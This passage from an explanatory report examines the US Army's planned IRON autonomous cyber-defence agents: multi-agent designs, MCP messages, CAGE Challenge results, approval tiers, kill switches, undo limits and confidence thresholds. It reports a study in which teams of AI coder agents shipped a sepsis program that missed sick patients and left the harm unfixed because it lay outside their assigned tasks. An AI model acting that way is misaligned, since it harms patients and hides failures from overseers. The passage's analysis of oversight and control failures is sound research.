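This would isolate LT-2209 within seconds and use no tokens. It would also isolate the laptop of an auditor who needed to use three new servers on her first day. The security team could add an exception for auditors, then another for people who change jobs, but someone has to anticipate each case. More elaborate playbooks can check other logs before acting if their writers specify which logs to check and what to look for.

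An AI agent can choose its next check based on what it has found. It could read a service ticket in which a manager explains the auditor's new duties in ordinary language, then compare the servers named there with those in the alert. It could also investigate a combination of events that no playbook covers. SOAR software would typically pass such a case to an analyst, who might not see it for hours.

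Before Project Griffin, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, expected that even modern SOAR tools would leave a "large gap" in how fast operators could respond to new threats. DIU's *Respond Software — Intelligent Security Operations Center* describes the search for a "virtual tier one operator" that would take over some of the triage and investigation normally done by junior analysts. IRON would go further by acting on its findings.

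An AI model is less predictable than a playbook. Given the same alert and data, a playbook takes the same branch every time, and testers can try each branch before anyone uses it. An AI model may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, or change its verdict because of a small difference in wording. Its decisions can also be harder to trace. An investigator can find the exact playbook rule that isolated a laptop, but a model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect what led to its answer.

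This makes one of the department's own requirements harder to meet. The NSA guidance calls for a process flow for every automated defence task and an independent audit before the task goes into operation. A playbook is already close to a process flow. Auditors could chart an AI agent's permitted commands and policy checks, but not every line of inquiry it might follow. They would have to test the agent on many varied cases and accept some uncertainty about how it would behave in others.

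Combining the two would keep much of the predictability. In the clerk's case, an AI model could gather the context and judge the threat, while ordinary code checked the policy, sent the command and updated the ticket. The model could still pick the wrong laptop, but it could not invent a new type of command or skip the policy check. Microsoft uses a similar arrangement in Defender, where AI correlates alerts before a standard isolation playbook runs. The Army has not said whether IRON will work this way, but a list of seven functions would suit this design well, because the code could reject any command not on the list.

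## How are several agents meant to work together?

The Army seems to expect several agents, though a single one could in principle handle the clerk's case from start to finish. DefenseScoop wrote in August that Project Griffin aims to build an "ecosystem of agents", and Harper used the same phrase in October. Wayne Sok said that multiple solutions would make up the defensive response, and he worried about "a bunch of agents roaming around" with weaknesses of their own. The notice that Intelligence Community News reprinted is less clear, because in it the Army asks for one "system" and one "capability", which could contain one agent or many, and doesn't use the word "ecosystem". The requirement for open API standards doesn't show which the Army wants, because a single agent would also need to connect to many tools.

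It is also unclear whether the two vendors are building parts of one system or competing versions of it. Sok's remark suggests they are building parts of one system. Keith Linenberger, the World Wide Technology (WWT) executive whom Harper quoted, described only his own firm's work with Crogl on API and MCP connections. He added that the prototype mirrors efforts for the Air Force, so WWT is probably adapting something it already has. He doesn't explain in his post how the agents would interact.

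Amazon's role is still unknown. It could supply the platform the agents run on, but that is a guess based on its cloud-computing business. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic in Autonomous Cyber Defense*, by two WWT employees (Wang and Dechene, 2024), studies teams of defending agents that learn by trial and error. The paper came out two years before Project Griffin, and nothing public connects it with the prototype.

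### A request and a reply in MCP

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools, in 2024. Without it, programmers may have to write a connector for every pairing of agent and tool, so ten agents and twenty tools could need 200 connectors. With MCP, each tool needs one server (a small program that translates requests for it) and each agent needs one client to send those requests, for a total of 30 servers and clients.

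The server first gives the agent a list of what the tool can do and what information each function needs. Suppose an agent is investigating the clerk's stolen password and wants to know whether her account had used the three servers before. Its request might look like this, with invented names in MCP's format:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_logins",
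            "arguments": {"user": "rlee", "days": 90,
                          "servers": ["FS-11", "FS-12", "DB-04"]}}}
```

The server turns the request into a search of the login records and replies:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
            "text": "3 logins found, all today, all from LT-2209."}],
            "isError": false}}
```

The matching `id` links the reply to its request, and the reply shows that the account had not accessed these servers in the previous three months. A command to cut off the laptop could have the same form, with a function such as `isolate_device` in place of `find_logins`.

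MCP standardises the messages, but it does not determine which agent should act or in what order. Two agents could send valid but contradictory commands about LT-2209. Developers can build coordination on top of MCP by turning "assign a task" or "send a message" into tools that agents call. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran their teams of agents this way in *Aligning AI Teams*. WWT's mention of MCP is therefore compatible with almost any way of organising IRON.

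### Three ways to divide the work

Three agents could share the clerk's case, with one covering endpoints, one user accounts and one software updates. In this example, the endpoint agent proposes isolating LT-2209. The update agent has detected a missing patch on the same laptop and proposes installing it, but that may be impossible once the laptop is off the network.

A developer could have a coordinator assign each part of the case to a specialist and approve the resulting commands. The agents could instead work as peers, each responsible for its own area, and settle disagreements among themselves. Or they could form a pipeline, where one agent gathers the context, the next judges the threat and the last sends the command.

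| Design | Conflicting orders | Duplicate work | Failure of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator sees both orders and can isolate first, patch later | The coordinator keeps a list of who is doing what | Another specialist can take over the task, but if the coordinator fails, new cases wait |
| Peers | The agents negotiate or follow a fixed rule, such as containment before patching | Two agents may investigate the same account unless they share a task list | The others carry on, but one area may have no defender |
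| Pipeline | Only the last agent sends commands, so most clashes arise between separate cases | Each stage runs once per case, but two alerts about one intruder may go through separately | Cases pile up behind the failed stage |

Peers also have a timing problem that isn't in the table. The update agent might check for objections, find none, and start the patch half a second before the endpoint agent's objection arrives. The usual remedy is a lock, which an agent uses to reserve the laptop before acting on it while the others wait. If that agent crashes, the other agents can't isolate the laptop until the lock expires, so the developer has to choose an expiry time long enough for a slow patch to finish but short enough for another agent to respond to a fast attack.

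An agent that gives wrong answers can do more harm than one that stops. In a pipeline, if the judging agent wrongly dismisses an alert as a false positive, the case ends before it reaches the last agent. A coordinator can spread its own misreading to every specialist. Peers have more chance to contradict each other, but this helps less if they all run on the same AI model, because they may all make the same mistake.

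Many real systems would mix these designs. For example, the six steps from alert to ticket form a pipeline, but a coordinator could still call on several specialists to gather the context.

### What the word "node" suggests

The words "orchestration node" in IRON's full name suggest that it is a coordinator, a single place where alerts arrive and orders go out. The Army's description of IRON as the "core decision-making context filter" fits that reading.

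The name is still weak evidence, partly because someone may have picked the words to spell "iron". In security products, orchestration usually means connecting tools rather than directing other agents, and a conventional SOAR playbook does it without any agents. A node can be any point in a network, so the Army could install one IRON at each of several sites, and those nodes would have to cooperate as peers.

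ARCYBER's Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles that include network analyst and analytic support, DefenseScoop reported in October. The agents would divide the work by speciality, as a human team does. But the task force has no announced role in Project Griffin, and the list of roles doesn't show which agent, if any, directs the others.

### An earlier military design: AICA

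Army researchers were working on cyber-defense agents well before AI models could operate security tools. In 2016 NATO set up a research group whose members included Alexander Kott of the Army Research Laboratory. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the group's design for an agent that runs on a vehicle, ship or drone. The design assumes that malware has already got in and that jamming may have cut the radio link, so neither a central system nor a human expert can help.

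The agent may take destructive action only on the computer where it runs. Even so, it might break that computer or delete important data. The group argued that commanders must weigh this risk against the deaths or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, divides the agent's work into five functions. Most have a rough equivalent in what the Army has asked of IRON:

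| AICA function | What the agent does | Closest public requirement for IRON |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world state identification | Collects data and recognises a compromise | Analyse alerts and separate genuine threats from false positives |
| Planning and action selection | Drafts responses and checks them against its goals and constraints | Analyse context and enforce policies |
| Collaboration and negotiation | Exchanges findings with other agents or a command centre and agrees on a conclusion | None between agents, only integration with existing tools |
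| Action execution | Acts, watches the effects and adjusts the plan | Send commands through PEPs, with an undo function |
| Learning and knowledge improvement | Uses experience to do better | None |

An AICA agent that cannot reach a satisfactory conclusion uses its collaboration function to send its data to other agents. They send back their own conclusions, and the group negotiates until it has a consistent answer. In the clerk's case, an agent on a file server might be unable to tell whether the login was genuine. An agent on LT-2209 could report that an unknown program had just read the saved passwords. Messages can reveal an agent to the attacker, so Kott expects it to work alone when communication is too dangerous. When there is no time to deliberate, it may fall back on simple rules that pair a condition with an action.

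AICA's execution function also goes further than IRON's published requirements. The agent monitors whether each command finished and, separately, whether it had the intended effect. After isolating LT-2209, it would check that the suspicious logins had stopped and change the plan if they had not. The Army's notice requires a ticket for the action but no such check. But IRON must keep a complete audit trail, whereas an AICA agent tries to stay hidden and reports to its controllers when they ask and the link permits.

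The two designs would fail in different circumstances. IRON would act through PEPs, so it would need a working connection to them, while AICA's designers assumed that such connections might be gone. Kott thinks local agents and a remote centre can coexist if they have a clear protocol for handing over responsibility and avoiding interference. The Army would need such a protocol for IRON and Defender, since both could isolate the same computer.

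AICA was a research plan. In *Release 2.0*, the group wrote that, to its knowledge, no agents with these capabilities were yet available. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) had already discussed a version with several agents, called MAICA. A contest, the AICA Challenge, produced one qualifying entry, which used code from an existing rule-based agent to explore the network and a language model to make the decisions.

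### Teams of defenders in CAGE Challenge 4

The best-known test of cooperating defenders is CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition that TTCP (2024) ran from February to May 2024. TTCP is a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that the organisers built an environment for testing teams of agents because single agents had struggled to scale to large networks. The paper's co-authors include staff of the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command and the National Security Agency.

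Five agents defend a simulated network over 500 steps, with none of them in charge. Each agent sees and guards only its own part of the network and can broadcast just one byte per step to the others. The team loses points when users cannot work or when the attacker disrupts a critical service, so scores are negative and a score nearer zero is better.

Most of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from its score. In the competition, however, the top four entries relied on hand-written rules. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the fifth-placed entry, the highest that did not rely on them.

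A fixed rule also helped in later work. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024) split each agent's job in two. A rule chose the type of task, which was recovery if a computer showed signs of malicious software and investigation otherwise. A trained component then chose the computer and the exact action. Agents using this method, called H-MARL Expert, averaged a score of −129.5 over 100 episodes, while trained agents without the split averaged −179.8. They mistakenly restored about 2 clean computers per episode, compared with 28 for the agents without the split. When the agents learned to choose the type of task instead of following the rule, the score fell to −181.6.

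In October 2026, *No One Architecture Fits All* still called H-MARL Expert the strongest known published defender for the challenge. Each of its five agents has its own internal hierarchy, but none directs the others. Its performance therefore supports separating the choice of task from its execution, but doesn't show whether the Army should put a coordinator above the team.

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) were the first to put language models into these teams. They used five bits of the single byte to show whose networks seemed to be the source of an attack, two to show the severity of the compromise, and one to show whether the sender was busy. In a mixed team, the language-model agent responded sensibly to many warnings but sometimes misread them, for example by attributing agent 3's message to agent 4.

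A team of only language models averaged −2,547 against several attackers, while a trained team averaged −493. The first team ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and each test had only two episodes. Today's models are far stronger, so the score is of historical interest. The simulator's one-byte limit forced the researchers to use a compact code, which may have contributed to the misread messages. IRON's agents could presumably exchange full sentences.

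The work most relevant to a coordinator is an audit by Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They added a scripted supervisor that could see exactly which computers the attacker held and ordered the responsible agents to restore them. The simulator silently discards any order that reaches an agent while it is busy. Rice and colleagues therefore compared orders sent at once with orders sent only to idle agents, for two teams, H-MARL Expert and a trained team called KEEP. The gains below are for a more destructive attacker than the standard one:

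| Team | Orders carried out when sent at once | Orders carried out when sent only to idle agents | Gain from waiting, points per episode |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KEEP | 60.5% | 99.0% | 172.7 |
| H-MARL Expert | 35.8% | 98.9% | 316.3 |

Without a supervisor, the two teams scored about −1,116 and −843 against this attacker, so the gains are large. Part of the loss came from the supervisor acting as if its order had got through when it hadn't, and waiting at least 32 steps before sending that agent another. Against the standard attacker, waiting improved scores by only 25 to 28 points, and H-MARL Expert did not do detectably better with the patient supervisor than with none.

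The silent discarding is specific to this simulator, and a real security tool may return an error or queue the order. A coordinator in IRON needs to know whether each order arrived and whether an agent carried it out. MCP's `isError` field can report a failure, but only if the tool's server fills it in correctly. Queuing can also hurt performance, because an order may be out of date by the time the agent is free. When Rice and colleagues held an order until the agent was free instead of making a fresh decision, H-MARL Expert lost about 30 points per episode, though KEEP showed no clear loss.

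Small score differences between teams in this challenge mean very little. In the audit, two identical copies of a defender scored up to 14.9 points apart on the same set of simulated networks, because the agents choose their actions partly at random. First and second place in the competition were only 4.65 points apart.

### When no agent takes responsibility

Reliable orders would not help if every agent left the overall result to the others. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Srinivasan and colleagues found it in teams of AI agents.

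In their main experiment, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents, all running on the same model. The finished program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions included two incompatible goals, catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The researchers compared the team with a single agent doing the whole job, with about 30 runs for each set-up, on five of Anthropic's Claude models.

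The teams' programs missed more sick patients than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. Testing one agent, or one team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a different team will behave.

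The transcripts suggest that the gap arose because the teams were less likely to test the complete program and to discover that it was harming patients. Even when they discovered the harm, they were less likely to try to fix it, because the fault lay outside each coder's assigned task. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained it much less consistently on the news task.

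The researchers then tried several remedies. These are the estimated gains on the sepsis task, measured against the ordinary team:

| Set-up | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24 |
| Group chat for the team | +13, not statistically significant |
| Written safety specification | +15 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26 |
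| Safety lead and written specification | +32 |

The safety lead had to check the whole system and could change any file, including other agents' work. Naming a lead worked well on average, but results varied across models. Adding the written specification made them more reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap.

The ordinary team already had a coordinator, a manager that divided the work much as an orchestration node might, but the gap still appeared. Telling the coders to pass safety concerns to the manager did not close it. So even if IRON has a coordinator, its designers would still need to make one agent responsible for the outcome of each incident.

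In the clerk's case, the endpoint agent could isolate LT-2209, and the account agent could see a correct password and find nothing wrong. Each would have done its job while the attacker logged in from another computer. An agent responsible for the whole incident would have to check whether the attacker still had access, and would need the authority to have the account disabled.

It is uncertain how far the results apply to network defence, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and none of the tasks involved defending a network. Their safety score also rewards erring towards treating more patients, whereas network defence has no obvious safe side to err on. Isolating a supply server might stop an intruder but also delay deliveries to a unit in the field. Commanders would have to decide which of those matters more on which systems, and a written specification for IRON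 would have to include their decisions.

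## What may the agents do without a person's approval?

The Army has not published a list of the actions that IRON may take alone. It has asked for a system that can act without a person, and for controls that let administrators decide when it does. Lt. Gen. Eubank, whose command is to run IRON, says that people currently stay in the loop for all the work his AI agents do.

### How officials describe the human role

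The notice that Intelligence Community News reprinted calls IRON "autonomous" and does not mention anyone approving its actions. Pugh expected a human operator to be involved for now, and he acknowledged at the August conference that autonomous responses raised "different levels of policy and legal questions", according to AFCEA.

Eubank was more definite. At the same conference he said that "humans are all responsible for risk" and that his command had not turned any agents loose (DefenseScoop, *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*). In October he described all current work as "safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

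Strictly, a human in the loop approves each action before it happens, while a human *on* the loop watches and can step in. Eubank seems to use "human in the loop" more loosely. Ceder writes that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. He also reports Eubank's claim that an agent can do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Nobody could approve every step at that speed, so people probably review much of the work afterwards. That may be good enough for analysis, where people can correct a mistake the next morning, but it would not be enough for isolating a server.

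The nearest thing to a public plan for loosening control is the method Eubank described for ARCYBER's own agents, rather than for IRON. People watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board inside ARCYBER then decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. Lawrence quoted him in October as saying the aim is to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He did not say what track record an agent needs before the board lets it work alone.

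Distinguishing responsibility from approval makes the statements easier to reconcile. A commander who lets IRON isolate any office laptop above a certain score has accepted the risk of every isolation that follows, even though nobody approves each one. Under such a rule, Eubank could truthfully say that humans carry all the risk.

After the April exercise, Pugh asked whether human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might have "a different risk appetite" in a conflict than in peacetime. Eubank told his staff to work out what a "risk acceptance continuum" would look like, according to Breaking Defense, but ARCYBER has not published one.

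### Thresholds and tiers

The main control over IRON is the confidence threshold, which Pentagon and Army administrators must be able to set, adjust and audit by hand, DefenseScoop reports. The article also mentions "higher tiers" of action, but the number of tiers and what belongs in each are not public. It is unclear whether a higher tier means more disruption, more autonomy or both.

An arrangement like the one below would fit the description, though every entry is invented:

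| Tier | Example | What IRON does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block one outside address for an hour | Acts at once and informs an analyst |
| 2 | Isolate an office laptop | Acts at once above a set score, otherwise asks |
| 3 | Patch a file server | Announces the action, waits, and goes ahead unless someone objects |
| 4 | Isolate a command server | Does nothing until a person approves |

DefenseScoop describes the "master kill switch" as a way to stop pending autonomous actions at higher tiers within seconds. This suggests that IRON may take at least some of the more serious actions unless someone intervenes, as in tier 3. If a person had to approve these actions, withholding approval would be enough to stop them. Without that requirement, an action could go ahead because the analyst was busy with another incident. This reading rests on a reporter's paraphrase, and the solicitation itself may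 be more precise.

### What the kill switch cannot stop

A kill switch is useful only if IRON waits long enough for someone to use it. When Defender stopped the attack on QNET, it completed the isolation 26 seconds after choosing a response. An analyst could hardly read the evidence in that time. A five-minute pause would let her read it, but would also give a real attacker five more minutes.

The switch would stop good actions along with bad ones. If IRON is about to isolate both the clerk's infected laptop and a healthy supply server, an analyst who uses the switch to save the server also leaves the laptop connected. As DefenseScoop describes it, the switch covers only the higher tiers, so wrong firewall blocks at the bottom tier might continue. The switch also would not undo finished actions. Half-finished actions may be worse than finished ones, because stopping a patch midway can leave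 a server unable to start.

### What undo cannot restore

The Army wants an "undo" function for finished actions, which would reverse the commands IRON has sent to PEPs. Reversing a command is often easy, but the harm may remain. Suppose IRON wrongly isolates a supply unit's server at 02:00 and the staff notice at 06:00. Releasing the server takes seconds, but the unit has been without it for four hours, and orders other units sent in the meantime may have failed.

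| Action | What undo can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary firewall block | The blocked connections | Messages that failed during the block |
| Isolating a host | Network access | The hours the unit worked without it |
| Patching | Sometimes the earlier version | Time lost to restarts, or data that the new version has altered |

Undoing one of IRON's actions is risky if the action was correct. Releasing an infected laptop, for example, lets the intruder back in. The undo function also has to account for changes people have made since the action. If an analyst tightened a firewall rule at 03:00, restoring the 02:00 version would delete her change.

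Administrators need the audit trail to tell which threshold to change, though it does not prevent any action. Each service ticket should record the threshold in force at the time, since administrators can change it, and whether a person approved, objected or never responded. Otherwise a reviewer who finds a wrongly isolated server cannot tell whether the model's assessment of the evidence was wrong or someone had set the threshold too low.

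### How certain should IRON be before it acts?

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real. Let *L* be the harm that the action averts if the attack is real, and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting brings an expected gain of *pL* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, so IRON should act when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*. The threshold, *p\**, is therefore

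*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose the action would avert 20 units of harm, measured in hours of lost work or any other common unit. A brief firewall block that does 1 unit of harm if wrong requires a certainty of only 1/21, or about 5%. Isolating a command server, which does 50 units of harm if wrong, requires 50/70, or about 71%. A single threshold for all of IRON's actions would therefore be a mistake. At 71%, IRON would let through many attacks that a brief block could have stopped, and at 5% it would cut off command servers on weak evidence.

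In the formula, *L* has to be the harm averted minus the disruption caused by the response, because isolating a command server takes it offline whether or not the attack is real. If isolation averted 20 units of harm but caused 50 units of disruption, it would make things worse even at 100% certainty. For some systems, it may be sensible to leave an infected server running while people remove the intruder.

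The formula also compares acting with doing nothing, and IRON will usually have the option of asking a person. Assume that the person always decides correctly. Acting at once then has just one advantage over asking, which is that it prevents the harm the attacker does during the wait. Call that harm *D*. It takes the place of *L*, and IRON should act alone only above *C* / (*C* + *D*). If a quarter of the 20 units of harm would occur during the wait, *D* is 5:

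| Action | Cost if wrong (*C*) | Certainty needed to beat doing nothing | Certainty needed to beat asking a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brief firewall block | 1 | 5% | 17% |
| Isolating an office laptop | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| Isolating a command server | 50 | 71% | 91% |

The case for letting the agents act without approval depends on how much damage happens before someone answers. An Army unit with an analyst on duty all night should set higher thresholds for IRON than one whose analysts have gone home. Real analysts also make mistakes, which would lower the figures in the last column somewhat.

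The same reasoning partly answers Pugh's question about war and peace. In a conflict, attacks may be faster and analysts overloaded. If all 20 units of harm would occur before anyone responded, the threshold for the command server would fall from 91% to 71%. But the server is also more valuable in a conflict. If losing it by mistake did 200 units of harm instead of 50, the threshold would return to 91%. War is a good reason to let IRON block more traffic on its own, but it is much less clear that war justifies letting IRON isolate the systems that commanders are using to fight.

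The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how the harms must compare for a given threshold to make sense. In the invented case of the stolen password, the policy let IRON isolate an office laptop once its score reached 0.90. If the alternative is to do nothing, that threshold makes sense only if a wrong isolation does nine times as much harm as a correct one prevents, or if the commander suspects that IRON's scores are too high.

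### Why the score has to be calibrated

All these figures depend on *p* being a real probability, and an AI model's confidence score might not be one. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. If IRON's scores are calibrated, about 80% of the alerts it scores at 0.80 should turn out to be attacks.

Suppose IRON isolates command servers on 100 alerts that it scores at 0.80, above the 71% threshold. The Army gains 20 units for each real attack and loses 50 for each false alarm. If 80 of the alerts are real attacks, the Army gains 1,600 and loses 1,000, for a net gain of 600. If only 50 are real, it gains 1,000 and loses 2,500, for a net loss of 1,500, even though every alert scored above the threshold.

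A language model can write "94% confident" without basing the number on how often it has been right. The vendors could check the model's scores against past alerts whose cause analysts know, and correct the scores. If alerts with a score of 0.94 proved real only 70% of the time, the policy software would treat 0.94 as 0.70. The vendors would have to repeat the check whenever they changed the model, and probably for each major part of the Army's patchwork network. Real attacks are rare, so the vendors would have the fewest past cases for checking the high scores, which matter most.

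IRON needs scores that are calibrated and also separate real attacks from false alarms. If one alert in 10,000 is real, a model that gives every alert a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it scores attacks and false alarms the same.

### When almost every alert is false

The rarity of attacks can make even a very accurate detector unreliable. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and it applies directly to IRON. Take a million alerts a day, of which 100 are real, and suppose that IRON correctly flags 95 of them. What matters then is the false-positive rate, the share of the 999,900 false alerts that IRON flags as attacks:

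| False-positive rate | Real attacks flagged | False alerts flagged | Share of flagged alerts that are real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90.5% |

If only 100 of a million alerts were real attacks, a system that caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless alerts would still be wrong about more than 99% of the alerts it flagged. Suppose IRON responded to each flagged alert with a brief firewall block, the least harmful action in the example. The 95 correct blocks would prevent 1,900 units of harm, but the 9,999 wrong ones would cause 9,999.

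At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, firewall blocks become better than doing nothing. At 0.01%, when about half the flagged alerts are real, so does isolating laptops. Isolating command servers requires a rate below roughly 0.004%, or 38 mistakes in a million alerts. These limits apply if IRON treats every flagged alert alike. If its scores were well calibrated, it could reserve the drastic actions for the few alerts with the highest scores.

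A vendor's demonstration can be misleading for the same reason. On a test set of 100 attacks and 100 harmless alerts, the system with the 1% false-positive rate would flag about 95 attacks and one harmless alert. About 99% of what it flagged would be real attacks, compared with under 1% on the live network. A model whose confidence was calibrated on the test set would therefore be badly overconfident on the live network.

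The 99% filter from the token-cost example would also help a great deal here if it kept all 100 attacks. If the agent then wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining harmless alerts, it would raise about 100 false alerts, as in the row for 0.01%. Neither stage needs an exceptionally low error rate if their errors are independent. They probably aren't, because the agent is also more likely to wrongly flag a harmless event that looks strange enough to pass the filter.

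Because attacks are rare, false alarms also limit how much people can review and approve. At a 1% false-positive rate, spending two minutes on each of the 10,094 daily alerts would take 336 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At 0.01%, it would take six and a half hours, about one person's shift. The Army therefore needs an accurate system even if a person approves everything. Approval also becomes a formality if the analyst reads only IRON's summary, because any log missing from IRON's investigation will also be missing from the summary.

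### Two defensive changes that caused outages

Faulty defensive changes have disrupted large organisations without any autonomous agent, and one came from a tool that IRON may use. On 13 January 2023, a faulty update to Microsoft Defender for Endpoint caused one of its rules to match harmless files, which Defender then deleted (Woodgate, 2023, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, Microsoft). The rule was meant to stop malicious code in Office documents from calling Windows functions. Most of the deleted files were Windows shortcuts, which open programs from the Start menu or taskbar. The fault affected only customers who had installed the update and had set the rule to block suspicious activity.

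The programs were still there, but without the shortcuts many users could no longer open them in the usual way. Microsoft had to offer administrators a script to help them recover. A week later it was still posting updates under the status "Restoring Service", according to a copy of its incident notice posted by AppRiver (2023). Correcting the rule prevented further deletions but did not restore the shortcuts already deleted. IRON's undo function could have the same problem if it reverses commands but not their consequences.

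The US military may have been exposed. ATO Pathways' *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to block Win32 imports* reproduces an entry, in the format of the Pentagon's security-configuration guides, that appears to require the same rule. No public account says whether military computers lost shortcuts that day. The case also shows how an error spreads when one vendor supplies the same logic to everyone. An analyst who misreads an alert might disable one computer, but a bad rule, or a bad threshold in IRON, would cause the same error wherever the same conditions arose.

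The more recent case involved patching, one of IRON's seven functions. On Tuesday 17 November 2026, the National Security Agency's classified internal network, NSA Net, suffered intermittent outages. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency told staff to stagger their arrival at its headquarters and had closed the site to most of them by evening. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to maintenance affecting PHP, a common programming language. ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026) reported that he saw no sign of a cyberattack.

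The network was working again on Wednesday, but managers kept staggering arrivals because logins put the most strain on it. By Friday the problem appeared to be fixed, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One of Matishak's sources said the agency's classified national security work had continued throughout.

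Nobody has suggested that an AI agent installed the patch, and Matishak wrote that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The outage is still relevant to IRON because it happened at an agency with exceptional technical expertise, and a patch can go wrong there whether or not the vulnerability is real. The formula defines *C* as the cost of acting when there is no attack, but a patch can impose that cost during a real attack too. This is a good argument for putting patches in a higher tier than temporary firewall blocks, or for having IRON try each patch on a few computers first.

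Both incidents were accidents. An attacker who understood IRON's thresholds might try to provoke such mistakes on purpose.

### What law and policy allow

The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy does not cover IRON. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, which probably describes IRON. The cyberspace exemption predates recent AI, since the previous version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also excluded cyberspace systems.

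The directive generally requires approval from three senior officials before formal development of the weapons it covers, and from three before fielding. IRON needs neither approval because the directive doesn't apply to cyberspace. Even if it did, the Army might avoid that review, because the department exempts some defensive systems under human supervision. One exemption covers systems that protect an installation against physical attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and the Army makes much the same argument for IRON. But that exemption is for systems supervised by an operator, so it would be a weaker precedent for the fully autonomous version that Pugh mentioned.

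The directive also reprints the department's AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in 2020 and which are worded to cover the department's AI in general. Under them, personnel must remain responsible for AI, its methods must be auditable, and the department must be able to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. IRON's audit trail and kill switch fit these principles well. But the principles are too general to determine whether IRON may isolate a server at 71% or 91% certainty, and there is no public evidence that the Army drew its requirements from them.

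US joint doctrine distinguishes defensive measures inside the military's own networks from responses that reach into someone else's. US Cyber Command can direct internal measures across the department's networks, and ARCYBER carries them out on the Army's portion. That authority covers isolating an Army laptop or blocking traffic at an Army firewall, but disabling the attacker's server would need separate orders.

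All of IRON's publicly known actions take place inside the Army's network. In October, Pugh spoke more broadly of using agents to scale "network defense and disruption", according to Harper, but he did not say what they would disrupt. Disruption could mean cutting off an intruder inside the Army's network, and the notice limits IRON to that network.

ARCYBER may have the authority to isolate a server that a division needs for an operation, but the division's commander will bear the consequences. The Army has not said whether such commanders could exempt their systems from IRON or set higher thresholds for them.

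The Pentagon does not appear to have published a rule in 2026 on AI agents that take defensive action. The nearest one is guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets procedures for developing software with the help of AI. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed it on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September, as reported by Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The guidance might affect how the vendors write IRON's code, but that is a different question from what a finished agent may do to a live network.

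For now, ARCYBER and its governance board seem to largely decide what the agents may do without a person's approval. The board's members and criteria are not public, and Eubank has not said whether the board will also rule on agents from outside vendors.

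## How well can AI agents investigate and contain attacks?

AI agents are fairly good at tracing an attack once they have an alert, and in one recent test the best design dismissed only 3% of the real attacks. They are worse at stopping an attacker without disrupting legitimate work, and at removing everything an attacker leaves behind. This evidence comes from recorded attacks and test networks, because no results for IRON itself are public. The Army uses other AI agents on its network but has published very few figures about them.

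### Tracing an attack from an alert

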